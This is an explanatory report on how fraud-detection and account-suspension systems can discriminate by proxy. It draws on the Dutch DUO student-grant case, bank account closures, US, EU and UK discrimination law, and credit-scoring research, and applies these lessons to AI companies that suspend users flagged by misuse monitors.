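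The table gives results from Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) for the students who held the grant in February 2014. "Non-European background" means that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. The last column compares students with this background to those of Dutch origin.

| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background | Likelihood compared with students of Dutch origin |
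|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | – |
| Rated high risk by the formula | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Chosen by staff for a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
| Visited, with no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 times |
| Visited, with misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | – |

The formula doubled the risk for students with a non-European background because its criteria correlated strongly with that background. These students made up 57.5% of those at the lowest vocational levels who lived within a kilometer of their parents, but 9.5% of university students who lived at least 50 kilometers away.

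Human selection made the gap much larger. Even among students the formula had rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to choose one with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The work instructions may explain part of the difference, because they excluded student houses from visits and directed attention to students registered with relatives. When an AI company relies on human reviewers to correct a biased score, reviewers who follow biased instructions can add to the bias instead.

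DUO also checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, which allows a partial test of whether this was proxy discrimination in the strict sense. According to the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, the samples gave too little evidence that education or age predicted misuse. Distance from the parents did predict it in 2014 but not in 2017, and apparently only for students in higher education. So education and age, two of the three criteria, acted as proxies for migration background without proven value for finding misuse. According to the same investigation, selecting students by risk was still effective overall.

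Inspectors found misuse in about 60% of their visits to students with a non-European background, but in only about one in six of their visits to everyone else. More of the first group may have been breaking the rules, but the gap could also reflect how staff chose whom to visit, or mistakes in the findings themselves. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that the students won one in four of the court cases. Algorithm Audit concluded that the random samples were too small to show which group misused the grant more.

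Uneven past scrutiny distorted DUO's records. Students of Dutch origin received fewer visits, so inspectors had fewer chances to catch those who cheated. Algorithm Audit calls this a magnifying-glass effect. A model trained on DUO's confirmed cases would have reproduced the distortion.

Appeals did not expose the problem either. Students with a non-European background made up 85% of those who objected in 2014, but DUO upheld objections equally often regardless of the student's origin. An AI company could find that appeals succeed at the same rate in every language and wrongly conclude that its monitor treats them all alike.

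### What the Dutch government had to pay back

The Dutch government apologized for indirect discrimination in March 2024. A court later annulled DUO's decision in one student's case, ruling that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because of how it had selected the student. Tweede Kamer (2024), a Dutch parliamentary paper, records both the annulment and the minister's plan to reverse every fine and repayment order imposed through this selection process between 2012 and June 2023. DataGuidance reports that the privacy regulator also found the processing of students' data unlawful.

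About 10,000 current and former students are to get their money back, at a total cost of €61 million, according to Ad Valvas' *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). In April 2026 the government accepted that it also owed damages. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) sets out the offers:

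- About 12,000 people who had a home visit but no penalty will receive an offer of €500.
- About 10,000 people who had a visit and a penalty will receive an offer of €2,000 plus interest, or can ask for an individual assessment.
- Up to 4,000 people who had a visit during trials between 2009 and 2012 can come forward themselves, because DUO does not have accurate records of who they were.

The ministry expects this to cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. Some of the money will go to people who really were living with their parents. The ministry accepts this because the evidence against them was unlawful too.

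The €500 offer is an acknowledgment that a check can harm someone even when it clears them. Counting only DUO's fines would have left out 12,000 home visits, just as counting only bans leaves out the lighter penalties on AI platforms.

DUO has chosen students for checks at random since July 2023. It still exempts vulnerable people, such as those who live in care institutions, but no longer exempts student houses.

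### Do banks close Muslim customers' accounts more often?

Bank account closures closely resemble AI bans in that a company cuts off a customer because it suspects a crime, often with little explanation. The evidence about which groups lose their accounts is much weaker than in the Dutch case.

In Britain, the Muslim Charities Forum's *Unfair Banking Practices Are Strangling Charities* reports that banks had rejected account requests from 68% of Muslim charities and closed accounts of 42%. Only 19 charities answered the survey, according to Newsio's *Muslim charities still being debanked despite Farage furore* (2025), so those percentages represent 13 and eight charities. Charities that had lost an account had more reason to respond, which would inflate the figures. But most of the charities feared that their reputation would suffer if people learned of a closure, so some of the worst affected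 may not have responded.

The survey has no comparison group, and other charities also struggle with banks. The forum cites a report in which more than 90% of charities had banking problems in the previous two years. "Problems" covers far more than closures, so the two figures cannot show whether Muslim charities fare worse. Many Muslim charities may also send money to war zones, where banks have a legal duty to look for terrorist financing. A researcher would have to compare Muslim and non-Muslim charities that work in the same countries to separate the effect of religion from the effect of destination.

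A much larger survey covers individuals, but it measures how many people have no bank account, not how many have lost one. The Islamic Information's *Debanking in the UK* reports figures from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator, that about one in 50 adults had no bank account, compared with one in ten Muslims. Some of those people may have lost an account, but others may never have had one, perhaps because a bank turned them down, they had recently arrived in the country, or they avoid interest for religious reasons.

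After the politician Nigel Farage lost his accounts in 2023, the FCA began its investigation of account closures by asking whether banks were closing accounts over customers' political views. The information it received from banks did not suggest that they were, and it decided to check that data further. This neither confirms nor refutes a pattern of closures by religion.

Two cases show how false information from outside a bank can lead it to penalize an organization. Middle East Eye reports that Finsbury Park Mosque in London lost its account after being falsely listed as a terrorist organization. The World Uyghur Congress, which campaigns for a mostly Muslim minority in China, had transfers blocked because of a blacklisting based on Chinese disinformation. Many banks can consult the same list, so one false entry could lead several of them to close an organization's accounts. Anthropic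 shares indicators of distillation with other companies, and these could spread a mistake in the same way.

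## When does discrimination law reach this kind of enforcement?

An AI company can break discrimination law through its misuse monitor without meaning to, but this depends heavily on where the user lives. British and EU law forbid unjustified indirect discrimination in services sold to the public, which very likely include AI subscriptions. In most of the United States, a user would have to prove that the company discriminated on purpose. No court appears to have decided such a claim against an AI company, so lawyers would have to argue from cases about jobs, housing and electricity.

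### How American courts test for disparate impact

Disparate impact entered American law in 1971 through an employment case, Griggs v. Duke Power. The company, a North Carolina electric utility, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had no evidence that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power without finding that it had intended to discriminate.

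The test that grew out of Griggs has three steps:

1. Disparity: the person suing shows that a particular policy harms a protected group disproportionately.
2. Justification: the defendant shows that the policy is necessary for a legitimate interest.
3. Less discriminatory alternative: the person suing can still win by showing that another policy would serve the same interest with less harm to the group.

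In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed 5–4 that people can also bring these claims under the Fair Housing Act. A nonprofit had accused Texas of concentrating subsidized housing in mostly Black neighborhoods. The state had approved tax credits for 49.7% of the units proposed in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, compared with 37.4% in areas at least 90% white.

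The Court warned that a gap like this is not enough unless the person suing identifies a policy that caused it, which the Court called a "robust causality requirement". The Court feared that without this requirement, organizations would adopt racial quotas to protect themselves from lawsuits. It added that a single decision, such as where to put one building, may not count as a policy.

Robust causality has been hard to show. According to the Texas Attorney General, whose side won, a lower court later dismissed the nonprofit's case because it had not proved that any state policy caused the disparity. The same nonprofit also sued Dallas-area landlords who refused tenants with government housing vouchers. Justia's *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019) reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal of that claim because the complaint did not allege enough about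 causation.

### A suspension for a shared address

Suppose an AI company suspends every account that shares an internet address with a flagged account. The company has 1,000,000 innocent users and 1,000 who misuse the service. The innocent users include 50,000 recent immigrants from one country, many of whom live in buildings where hundreds of people share an internet address. The company could instead suspend an account only if it also shares a payment card or device with the flagged one.

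| Rule | Misusers caught | Innocent immigrants suspended | Other innocent users suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared address alone | 900 of 1,000 | 1,500 (3%) | 4,750 (0.5%) |
| Shared address plus a shared card or device | 870 of 1,000 | 100 (0.2%) | 950 (0.1%) |

Under the company's rule, an innocent immigrant is six times as likely as anyone else to lose an account. The rule is clearly a policy because software applies it to everyone, whereas a reviewer's decision to ban one unusual customer might not count as one.

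The company would argue that it did not cause the disparity, because internet providers and landlords decided who has to share an address. The voucher case suggests that some courts would be receptive to this defense, since the landlords in that case had not decided who received vouchers either. But in Griggs, Duke Power had not created the segregated schools that left Black workers with fewer diplomas, and it still lost. Griggs seems the better comparison, because nobody would have lost an account without the company's rule.

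Causation would be much harder to show if the monitor combined hundreds of signals. The user might not know that her address mattered, and if a graph neural network made the prediction, the company might struggle to say how much. Employment law offers a partial solution by letting a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated. It is unclear whether courts would do the same for an AI subscription.

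The company could easily show a legitimate interest in stopping fraud and attacks. It would also have evidence that accounts near a scammer are riskier than average. But the company has to justify suspending those accounts, and that evidence may justify only a closer look at them.

The dispute would probably depend on how well an alternative rule would serve the company's interest. Requiring a second link would spare 5,200 innocent people, including 1,400 of the immigrants, but it would miss 30 more misusers. A court might well decide that this rule serves the company about as well if those 30 people send spam, but the company has a good reason to keep the first rule if one of them is a violent person returning after a ban.

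The user would have to prove most of this with figures that only the company has. American courts can order a company to hand over records, but usually only after a claim survives an early motion to dismiss, so a user who cannot yet name the signal that led to her suspension could have her claim dismissed before she sees any data.

### A suspension influenced by language

A monitor that treats a language as a warning sign is harder to defend because the disparity is easier to show. The rule directly burdens speakers of that language, most of whom may share a national origin. But American courts have not always treated language as equivalent to national origin, especially for bilingual people who could have used English.

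The company would struggle most with justification. In the earlier example of a propaganda cluster, almost everyone who shared the operators' language was innocent. The company would need evidence that using language as a signal still improved detection after accounting for what each user asked for. An obvious alternative would be to drop language from the score.

A company can also use a conversation's language to reduce mistakes, for example by sending a flagged conversation in Vietnamese to a reviewer who reads Vietnamese. Discrimination law gives the company little reason to stop.

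### Which federal laws cover an AI subscription?

The three steps matter only if a law covers the service and allows disparate-impact claims. Most federal laws that allow these claims do not cover this kind of service. Employment law covers employers, so it would not help a freelance designer whom OpenAI had banned, though it might help workers whose employer dismissed everyone with a banned account. The Fair Housing Act is irrelevant. Credit law does not cover a prepaid subscription. A business that pays for its usage at the end of the month might argue that this is credit, but a ban for suspected misuse is not an ordinary lending decision.

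Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers programs that receive federal funding, such as most universities. Selling software to the government does not normally make a company a recipient of such funding. In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, fits an AI subscription much better because it gives people of every race the same right to make contracts. But the Supreme Court decided in 1982 that the law forbids only intentional discrimination. In 2020, in a case against the cable company Comcast, the Court added that the person suing must show that the loss would not have happened but for race. Section 1981 covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics, but not on national origin alone.

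In a 1979 constitutional case, the Supreme Court explained that discriminatory intent requires choosing a rule because of its effect on a group, not merely despite knowing that it will hurt the group. An internal message proposing a time-zone check to remove ethnic Chinese users would be strong evidence of intent. The evidence would be much weaker if the message proposed the check to find people in a country where the service is unavailable.

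Public-accommodation law forbids discrimination by businesses that serve the public, but the federal version lists physical places such as hotels, restaurants and theaters. In 2003 a federal court dismissed a Muslim customer's claim over harassment in AOL's chat rooms, partly because a chat room was not such a place. Courts disagree about whether websites count under a separate law that protects people with disabilities. Even if an AI service counted as a public accommodation, the federal public-accommodation law probably would not allow a claim without intent to discriminate.

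### Two state laws that may go further

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers business establishments "of every kind whatsoever". In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy lawyer could sue Square, an online payment company whose terms excluded bankruptcy lawyers, even though he had read the terms on its website and left without signing up. The court did not decide whether the Act protects occupations.

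The Act prohibits discrimination based on citizenship, immigration status and primary language, as well as race and national origin. It generally requires intentional discrimination, so it would not help someone suspended under a neutral rule about shared addresses. But if a company deliberately programmed its monitor to treat Vietnamese prompts as suspicious, a Vietnamese speaker in California would have a good argument that the company had treated her differently because of her language. She would not need to show that anyone at the company disliked Vietnamese speakers.

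New Jersey allows discrimination claims without proof of intent. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) apply the three steps to public accommodations and contracts, among other areas, and protect nationality as well as national origin. The rules use the definition of "public accommodation" in the state's Law Against Discrimination, whose list of examples is open-ended. In a 1999 case about the Boy Scouts, New Jersey's highest court decided that a "place" need not have a fixed location, though the US Supreme Court reversed the decision on other grounds. An online service could therefore be covered, but this is untested for AI.

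The rules on contracts may be more useful to an AI user because they do not require a place. One of their examples is a contractor who refuses bids from anyone living in an area where most residents are people of color. An AI company does something similar when it refuses service to everyone at an internet address that many people share. But the rules' examples all concern businesses bidding for work, so a court might hesitate to apply the rules to a consumer's subscription.

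New Jersey also makes it easier to gather evidence. A claimant needs more than anecdotes, but the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights lists national statistics, census data and surveys among the evidence that may be relevant, so a user could start with public data on who has to share internet addresses. The rules also require a business that relies on a vendor's system to take reasonable steps to ensure the system complies, so a New Jersey study app that blocked students because of an AI provider's flags could not simply blame the provider.

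A court may overturn these rules. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the association filed suit on September 3. It argues that the rules push lenders to consider race, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that federal law overrides them. It wants a judge to strike down all the rules, or at least those on housing and home lending. If the judge struck down only those, an AI user could still rely on the rest.

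New Jersey has said that its disparate-impact rules "do not create additional liability", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD* (2025). If so, an AI user might be able to sue under the original statute even without the rules, unless the judge decided that disparate-impact liability was itself unconstitutional. The judge does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

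### Could Section 230 block a claim?

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, could defeat a claim that state law would otherwise allow. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts have interpreted this broadly enough to protect many decisions to remove users and their posts. When Facebook blocked a Sikh group's page in India, the group sued for discrimination. A federal court in California dismissed the claim under Section 230 in 2015, and an appeals court agreed two years later. Section 230 has exceptions for areas such as federal criminal law and intellectual property, but not for civil rights.

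Facebook had published the Sikh group's page, whereas an AI company usually keeps a user's prompts private and answers with text that its own model generated. A suspended user could therefore argue that she was suing over the company's refusal to sell her a service, not over publishing.

This argument works better against similarity-based enforcement than against a ban for what someone typed, because a payment card or an internet address is not a post the company declined to carry. The company could reply that its whole service consists of processing users' information, so every suspension is a decision about whose information to accept. Courts have not settled the question.

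Another part of Section 230 protects companies that restrict material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. A user with evidence of deliberate ethnic discrimination could dispute the company's good faith, but a neutral rule that happened to burden one group would be harder to challenge this way.

### How federal policy changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*, the order also told agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority. An executive order cannot repeal a law, so people can still bring disparate-impact claims under employment law, where Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991, and under the Fair Housing Act.

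The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules that December. It argued that organizations at risk of liability for unequal results will start balancing outcomes by race, which it considers a form of discrimination. The change applies only to organizations that receive the department's funding.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made a similar change to Regulation B, which implements the main law against credit discrimination. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that since July 21, 2026, the regulation has expressly excluded the "effects test", credit law's name for disparate impact. The test had been part of the regulation since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

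States and private groups have opposed the change to credit rules. In December 2025, 21 attorneys general urged the regulator not to make it (Orrick, *Attorneys general pen letter against CFPB’s amendments to Regulation B*, 2025). Four fair-lending organizations and consultancies sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026 (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). The civil rights group National Urban League and an association of community developers filed another lawsuit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the credit change or the Title VI change.

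These changes directly take little protection away from AI users, because the laws involved barely covered AI subscriptions. The indirect effect may be larger, because federal agencies that could have demanded a company's data and brought a test case now have orders to avoid disparate-impact cases. The argument that disparate-impact claims force companies to consider race is also central to the New Jersey lawsuit. If it succeeds, it could threaten similar laws in other states.

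### The shopkeeper and the electricity meters

In the closest precedent, a Bulgarian electricity company suspected a whole neighborhood of theft. Law & Religion UK's *Discrimination, equal treatment, electricity and collateral damage* (2015) describes how CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria installed meters about 6 m above the ground, instead of the usual 1.7 m, in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa. Customers could no longer check how much electricity they were using. The company said it had raised the meters because people in the district had tampered with meters and made illegal connections.

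Anelia Nikolova ran a grocery shop in the district. She was not Roma, but she complained that the company had discriminated against her because of her neighbors' ethnicity. A Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the EU's Race Equality Directive, which covers goods and services offered to the public.

At the hearing, the judges asked how CHEZ chose where to raise the meters. According to EU Law Analysis' *Racial discrimination collateral damage* (2015), the company's lawyer said its engineers looked at the district and did not know individual customers' payment records. Customers could not appeal, and the company had done the same in "ten or twenty" districts. CHEZ had thus raised an honest customer's meter because of the district it was in, which is very close to suspending an account because of its internet address.

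The court ruled in July 2015 that Nikolova could complain because the measure put her at the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbors. Traveller Law Database's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v. Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* notes that the protection applies regardless of who is affected. If the company raised the meters because the residents were Roma, that would be direct discrimination. If it acted only because of tampering, the measure could still be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it.

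In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that preventing tampering could be a legitimate reason. But the company had to prove, not just assert as common knowledge, that tampering had happened and that a serious risk remained. It also had to show that no milder measure would have worked and that the benefits outweighed the harm. The court gave weight to the fact that the measure covered everyone in the district and stigmatized them.

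According to a summary of the European Court of Justice's press release (2015), the practice "seems to be disproportionate" even if people had abused the meters. The court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges, but Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity*, an advocacy group's account, presents the practice as unjustifiable under the ruling. It also reports that the company agreed to change the meters' height before the Bulgarian court gave judgment.

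### How far does the ruling protect AI users?

An AI company that suspended everyone at a shared address would face similar questions. It would need records of the misuse and a reason to expect more. It would also have to explain why it could not examine the accounts individually, or restrict them briefly while it did so. Misuse happens in particular accounts, just as tampering happens at particular electricity meters, so a court would want to know why the company suspended the other users at that address.

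A suspended AI user has a stronger complaint than Nikolova in one respect, because the user loses the service and she kept her electricity. The complaint is weaker in other respects. People can live without a chatbot more easily than without power, and a suspended account does not publicly mark its owner as a suspected thief. The ethnic pattern was also obvious in Dupnitsa, while an outsider looking at a list of suspended accounts might not see one.

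In 2017, the EU court's ruling in Jyske Finans made such patterns harder to use. A Danish lender had asked a customer for extra proof of identity because his driving license showed he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The lender's rule, meant to prevent money laundering, applied to people born outside the EU and a few neighboring countries. The court found no discrimination by ethnic origin, because a country of birth does not by itself determine a person's ethnicity and the rule did not single out a particular ethnic group.

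The directive also excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. A monitor that flags speakers of a minority language such as Kurdish could therefore carry more legal risk than one that disadvantages users from dozens of poorer countries, even if the second harms more people. National laws in some EU countries offer wider protection.

EU rules partly offset the secrecy of misuse monitors. Once a user presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to show there was none. It does not have to hand over its data on request, but a court can count a refusal against it. A comparison of error rates by migration background, like the one in the Dutch student grant case, would provide the kind of facts a user needs.

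Britain kept the principle in CHEZ after leaving the EU. Since January 2024, section 19A of the Equality Act has let people claim indirect discrimination even if they do not belong to the disadvantaged group. The claimant must show that a rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and puts the claimant at substantively the same disadvantage. The company can defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

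Suppose a Welsh student lives in a London apartment block whose residents share an internet address and are mostly of Somali origin. One resident runs scams with a chatbot, and the AI company suspends every account in the building. If the company's rule disadvantages people of Somali origin among its British users, the student can bring the same claim as her neighbors. The Equality Act's definition of race also includes nationality, so it protects some users whom the EU directive does not.

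In Essop v Home Office (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants must show that a rule disadvantages their group but need not explain why. The case concerned a civil service test that older candidates and those from ethnic minorities passed less often, for reasons nobody knew. The student would therefore need evidence that the address rule disadvantages people of Somali origin, but she would not have to explain why they live in crowded buildings.

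### What would an AI company say in its defense?

The company would first defend the monitor as a security measure. It would say that it doesn't know its users' ethnicity and looks only for signs of misuse, which can be a matter of life and death, as in the Tumbler Ridge case. It would also argue that explaining the monitor in court would teach attackers which signals to avoid.

An AI provider would also argue that a private business can choose its customers, and that users agree to terms allowing it to suspend them. If every gap between groups made the provider liable, it might start adjusting its thresholds by ethnicity, which is close to what the US Supreme Court feared in Inclusive Communities.

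Lack of intent is a complete defense to a Section 1981 claim. In Britain and the EU, good intentions and contract terms cannot excuse unjustified indirect discrimination, so the company would have to justify the enforcement on security grounds.

A good reply would accept that a shared address justifies investigating an account and perhaps restricting it briefly. But the company can usually check what each person has done before it makes a suspension permanent. In the translator's office, that check could keep out the scammer without removing thirty other tenants. The company also wouldn't need to consider anyone's ethnicity, because it could stop using an address as the only reason for a suspension and apply that rule to everyone. The Supreme Court recommended neutral remedies like this in Inclusive Communities.

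A company's security defense is stronger when it is targeting coordinated networks, because checking each account separately may not expose them. Courts would probably also allow more leeway when a banned user had threatened violence. In either case, evidence of why the company trusted the links between accounts would help its defense more than a general warning about dangerous people.

### Who has a realistic claim?

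The examples in the table assume that the user is innocent and can either show which signal the company used or persuade a court to let them find out.

| User | Most promising claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Londoner suspended over an address shared with many strangers | Indirect discrimination, through section 19A if the user is outside the disadvantaged group | Showing that the rule disadvantages a racial group |
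| Kurdish speaker in Germany whose language raised a suspicion score | Indirect discrimination by ethnic origin | Showing that the monitor used the language |
| Vietnamese speaker in California whose language raised a suspicion score | Intentional discrimination under the Unruh Act | Proving that the company chose to use language, and Section 230 |
| New Jersey resident suspended over a crowded address | Disparate impact under state law | Uncertain coverage of AI services, Section 230 and the lawsuit against the rules |
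| Texan suspended over a crowded address | Section 1981 | Proving racial intent |
| Recruiter suspended for pasting in security experts' résumés | Usually none in discrimination law | Occupation is rarely a protected characteristic |

The Londoner probably has the best chance of winning, because British law covers services sold to the public, doesn't require proof of intent, and prohibits discrimination based on nationality. The Texan has almost no chance of winning without an internal message showing intent to discriminate.

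Even with a strong claim, someone who has lost a $20 subscription would rarely pay a lawyer and a statistician to recover it. Nikolova took her complaint to Bulgaria's anti-discrimination commission, and similar public bodies exist across the EU and in Britain. Such a body could gather complaints from many users and look for a pattern that no single user could see.

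## What has credit scoring taught about judging people by others' conduct?

A public body looking for such a pattern at an AI company would have little earlier work to follow, but regulators and researchers have studied lenders for decades. Lending is comparable because lenders predict how people will behave, partly from how similar people have behaved, and restrict those who look risky.

### Judged by other shoppers, or by a name

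In late 2008, Kevin Johnson of Atlanta found that American Express had cut his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800. Johnson ran a public relations firm, had a credit score of 764 out of 850, and said he had never made a late payment. Cuomo, Shaylor and colleagues (2009) report in *'GMA' Gets Answers* that one reason in the company's letter was that other customers who had used their cards where Johnson recently shopped "have a poor repayment history with American Express".

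Cutting someone's credit limit can also hurt their standing with other lenders, because credit scores tend to fall when people use a larger share of their available credit. If Johnson had owed $2,000, the cut would have raised his share from 19% to 53% with no new spending, and other lenders might then have seen a lower score.

Within days of the television broadcast about Johnson, American Express told Good Morning America that it had stopped using shopping patterns in its model. It said it had never made a cut solely because of where a customer shopped. According to ABC News, a spokeswoman called the policy a mistake and denied that the company had ever kept a list of "blacklisted merchants". The company would not tell customers whether particular stores had counted against them.

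American Express may well have had statistics to support the policy. Suppose that 5% of all cardholders default, compared with 8% of those who shop at a certain discount store. Shopping there predicts default, although 92% of the store's shoppers pay. But if people with scores above 750 default at a rate of 1% wherever they shop, knowing where someone like Johnson shops doesn't improve the company's prediction.

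In June 2008, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, sued CompuCredit, which marketed credit cards to people with poor credit. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008) alleges that CompuCredit cut the credit limits of people who used their cards for cash advances or at places such as marriage counselors, tire retreading shops, bars, pawnshops and massage parlors. It sometimes cut a limit below what the customer already owed and then charged a fee for exceeding it. These were the customers' own purchases, but a counselor's bill presumably looked risky only because other people with similar bills had failed to repay.

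The FTC accused CompuCredit of deceiving customers by hiding the scoring model while inviting them to use their credit "whenever and wherever you want". It did not object to the scoring itself. CompuCredit settled that December without admitting a violation. The FTC (2008) estimated that customers would receive more than $114 million in credits, but these were for fees, a large part of the case. The settlement therefore leaves largely open whether a lender could use such a model if it disclosed it.

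The credit bureau TransUnion relied on a much weaker resemblance when it sold businesses a service that marked people as a "potential match" to a US government sanctions list, which includes terrorists and drug traffickers. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, TransUnion compared only first and last names, so it wrongly marked many people. A date of birth, which many credit files contain, could have cleared some of them. In 2011, a car dealership in California told Sergio Ramirez that he could not buy on credit because he was on a "terrorist list".

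Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people. According to the Federalist Society, a jury awarded each of them nearly $1,000 for the violations and more than $6,000 in punitive damages, over $60 million in total. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue* (2021) reports that an appeals court reduced this to $40 million. In 2021, the Supreme Court decided 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue over the false matches. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files. In a dissent quoted by Courthouse News, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that all 8,185 should have been able to sue because TransUnion had violated their rights.

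Under the majority's reasoning, an AI user with a mistaken suspicion score might have no claim in federal court until the company acted on the score or shared it with someone else.

### Scoring people by their friends

Some lenders have looked directly at applicants' social networks. Lenddo, which operated in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines, reportedly scored consenting applicants partly by who their friends on social media were. *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of when this should help, but does not test it on real loans.

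In their model, the lender cannot see how creditworthy someone really is. It has an imperfect estimate from the person's own financial record, and a similar estimate for each friend. People are more likely to become friends if they are similarly creditworthy, so a friend's record provides some information about them. The lender's best estimate is:

estimate = (c × own record + w × sum of friends' records) ÷ (c + w × number of friends)

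Here c measures how reliable one person's record is, and w = c ÷ (c + 1). A friend's record therefore counts 1/(c + 1) times as much as the person's own.

Suppose an applicant's record is one point above average and each of her four friends' records is one point below. If records are unreliable, with c = 1, each friend's record counts half as much as hers. The four together outweigh her own, and the lender rates her a third of a point below average. If records are reliable, with c = 9, each friend's record counts only a tenth as much as hers, and the lender rates her 0.43 points above average.

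Johnson had years of payments by which a lender could judge him, but first-time borrowers have no such record. This helps explain why network scoring appeals to lenders in countries where many people have no credit history. By the same reasoning, links to a flagged account can do the most damage to AI users who have just signed up, because they have little history of their own.

In this model, friends' records always make the estimate more accurate if people choose their friends without regard to credit. But people may choose differently once they know that friends affect their credit. Wei and colleagues show that they would turn away friends with weaker records, and that even people with poor credit would avoid each other. Everyone would have fewer friends, but those friends would be more similar to them and therefore more informative.

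When people become more selective about their friends, the effect on the accuracy of network scoring depends on how reliable individual records are. Accuracy here is one divided by the variance of the lender's error. If the average number of friends drops from ten to five, accuracy falls from 6 to 5 when c, the reliability of individual records, is 1, but rises from 18 to about 23 when c is 9. Network scoring can therefore get worse for the lenders who most need it, those with unreliable individual records.

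Wei and colleagues also describe benefits of network scoring. A creditworthy immigrant with no financial record could qualify for a loan because of her friends, and people might manage their money better if their friends did too. But they warn that network scoring could discriminate by race if friends tend to share a race as well as a level of credit risk.

AI users can seldom adapt in the same way, because they rarely know which links count against them. An honest user who did know might stop sharing a device with a colleague. A reseller could fill its network with innocent customers. Wei and colleagues did not model people who trade friendships to improve their scores, but expect this would make scores less reliable.

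### Testing credit scores for proxies

Ordinary American credit scores use a person's own borrowing history, but that history could still act as a proxy for race. Congress ordered a study of this possibility, which the Federal Reserve published as *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Staff matched the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people to Social Security data on race, ethnicity and sex, and built their own scoring model from the credit records.

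The staff then refitted the model on data from people of one race only, so that a feature that worked only as a proxy for race would lose its weight. Scores barely changed, and the staff concluded that no feature was a substantial proxy for race or ethnicity.

Black and Hispanic people still had much lower average scores than white and Asian people. Accounting for estimated income and location narrowed the gaps but did not always close them. A model can therefore pass a proxy test and still reject people from one group much more often than people from another.

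A similar test for age gave a different result. The length of a person's credit history was partly a proxy for age, but it also predicted repayment among people of similar ages, so removing it would have made the model noticeably worse. The staff suggested keeping it but giving it only the weight it had in the age-neutral model, which would remove the age effect with less loss of accuracy than dropping it entirely.

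The finding closest to similarity-based enforcement is that recent immigrants repaid better than their credit scores predicted. Their American credit histories were short, so their records resembled those of young people, who tend to repay less reliably. A careful 45-year-old who had just moved to the United States could get a worse score because of how 22-year-olds repaid.

The correction for age would have raised the scores of older people in general but lowered those of recent immigrants, whom the original model already underrated. The Federal Reserve suggested collecting more information instead, such as rent payments and credit histories from immigrants' home countries.

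### Less reliable scores for people with thin files

A credit score can also be less reliable for one group. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit records of 50 million anonymous consumers to data on their mortgages and backgrounds. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, by how often it rated a future defaulter as riskier than a reliable payer. By this measure, it performed 7% to 9% worse for minority or low-income mortgage applicants.

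Nobody can see how a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage, and studies of bans have the same kind of problem. Blattner and Nelson therefore looked at whether rejected applicants fell behind on other debts, such as car loans. In a separate analysis, they used the fact that banks lend more freely just before regulators examine how well the banks serve their communities, which let them see how borderline applicants behaved when a bank accepted them.

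Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group and tried advanced machine learning, but the gap in reliability hardly changed. Differences in the credit files explained about half of it. Some people had thin files, with few loans or only a few years of history, and others had past defaults or little variety in their loans. Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted, and seemed to reflect real differences in how predictable their future payments were.

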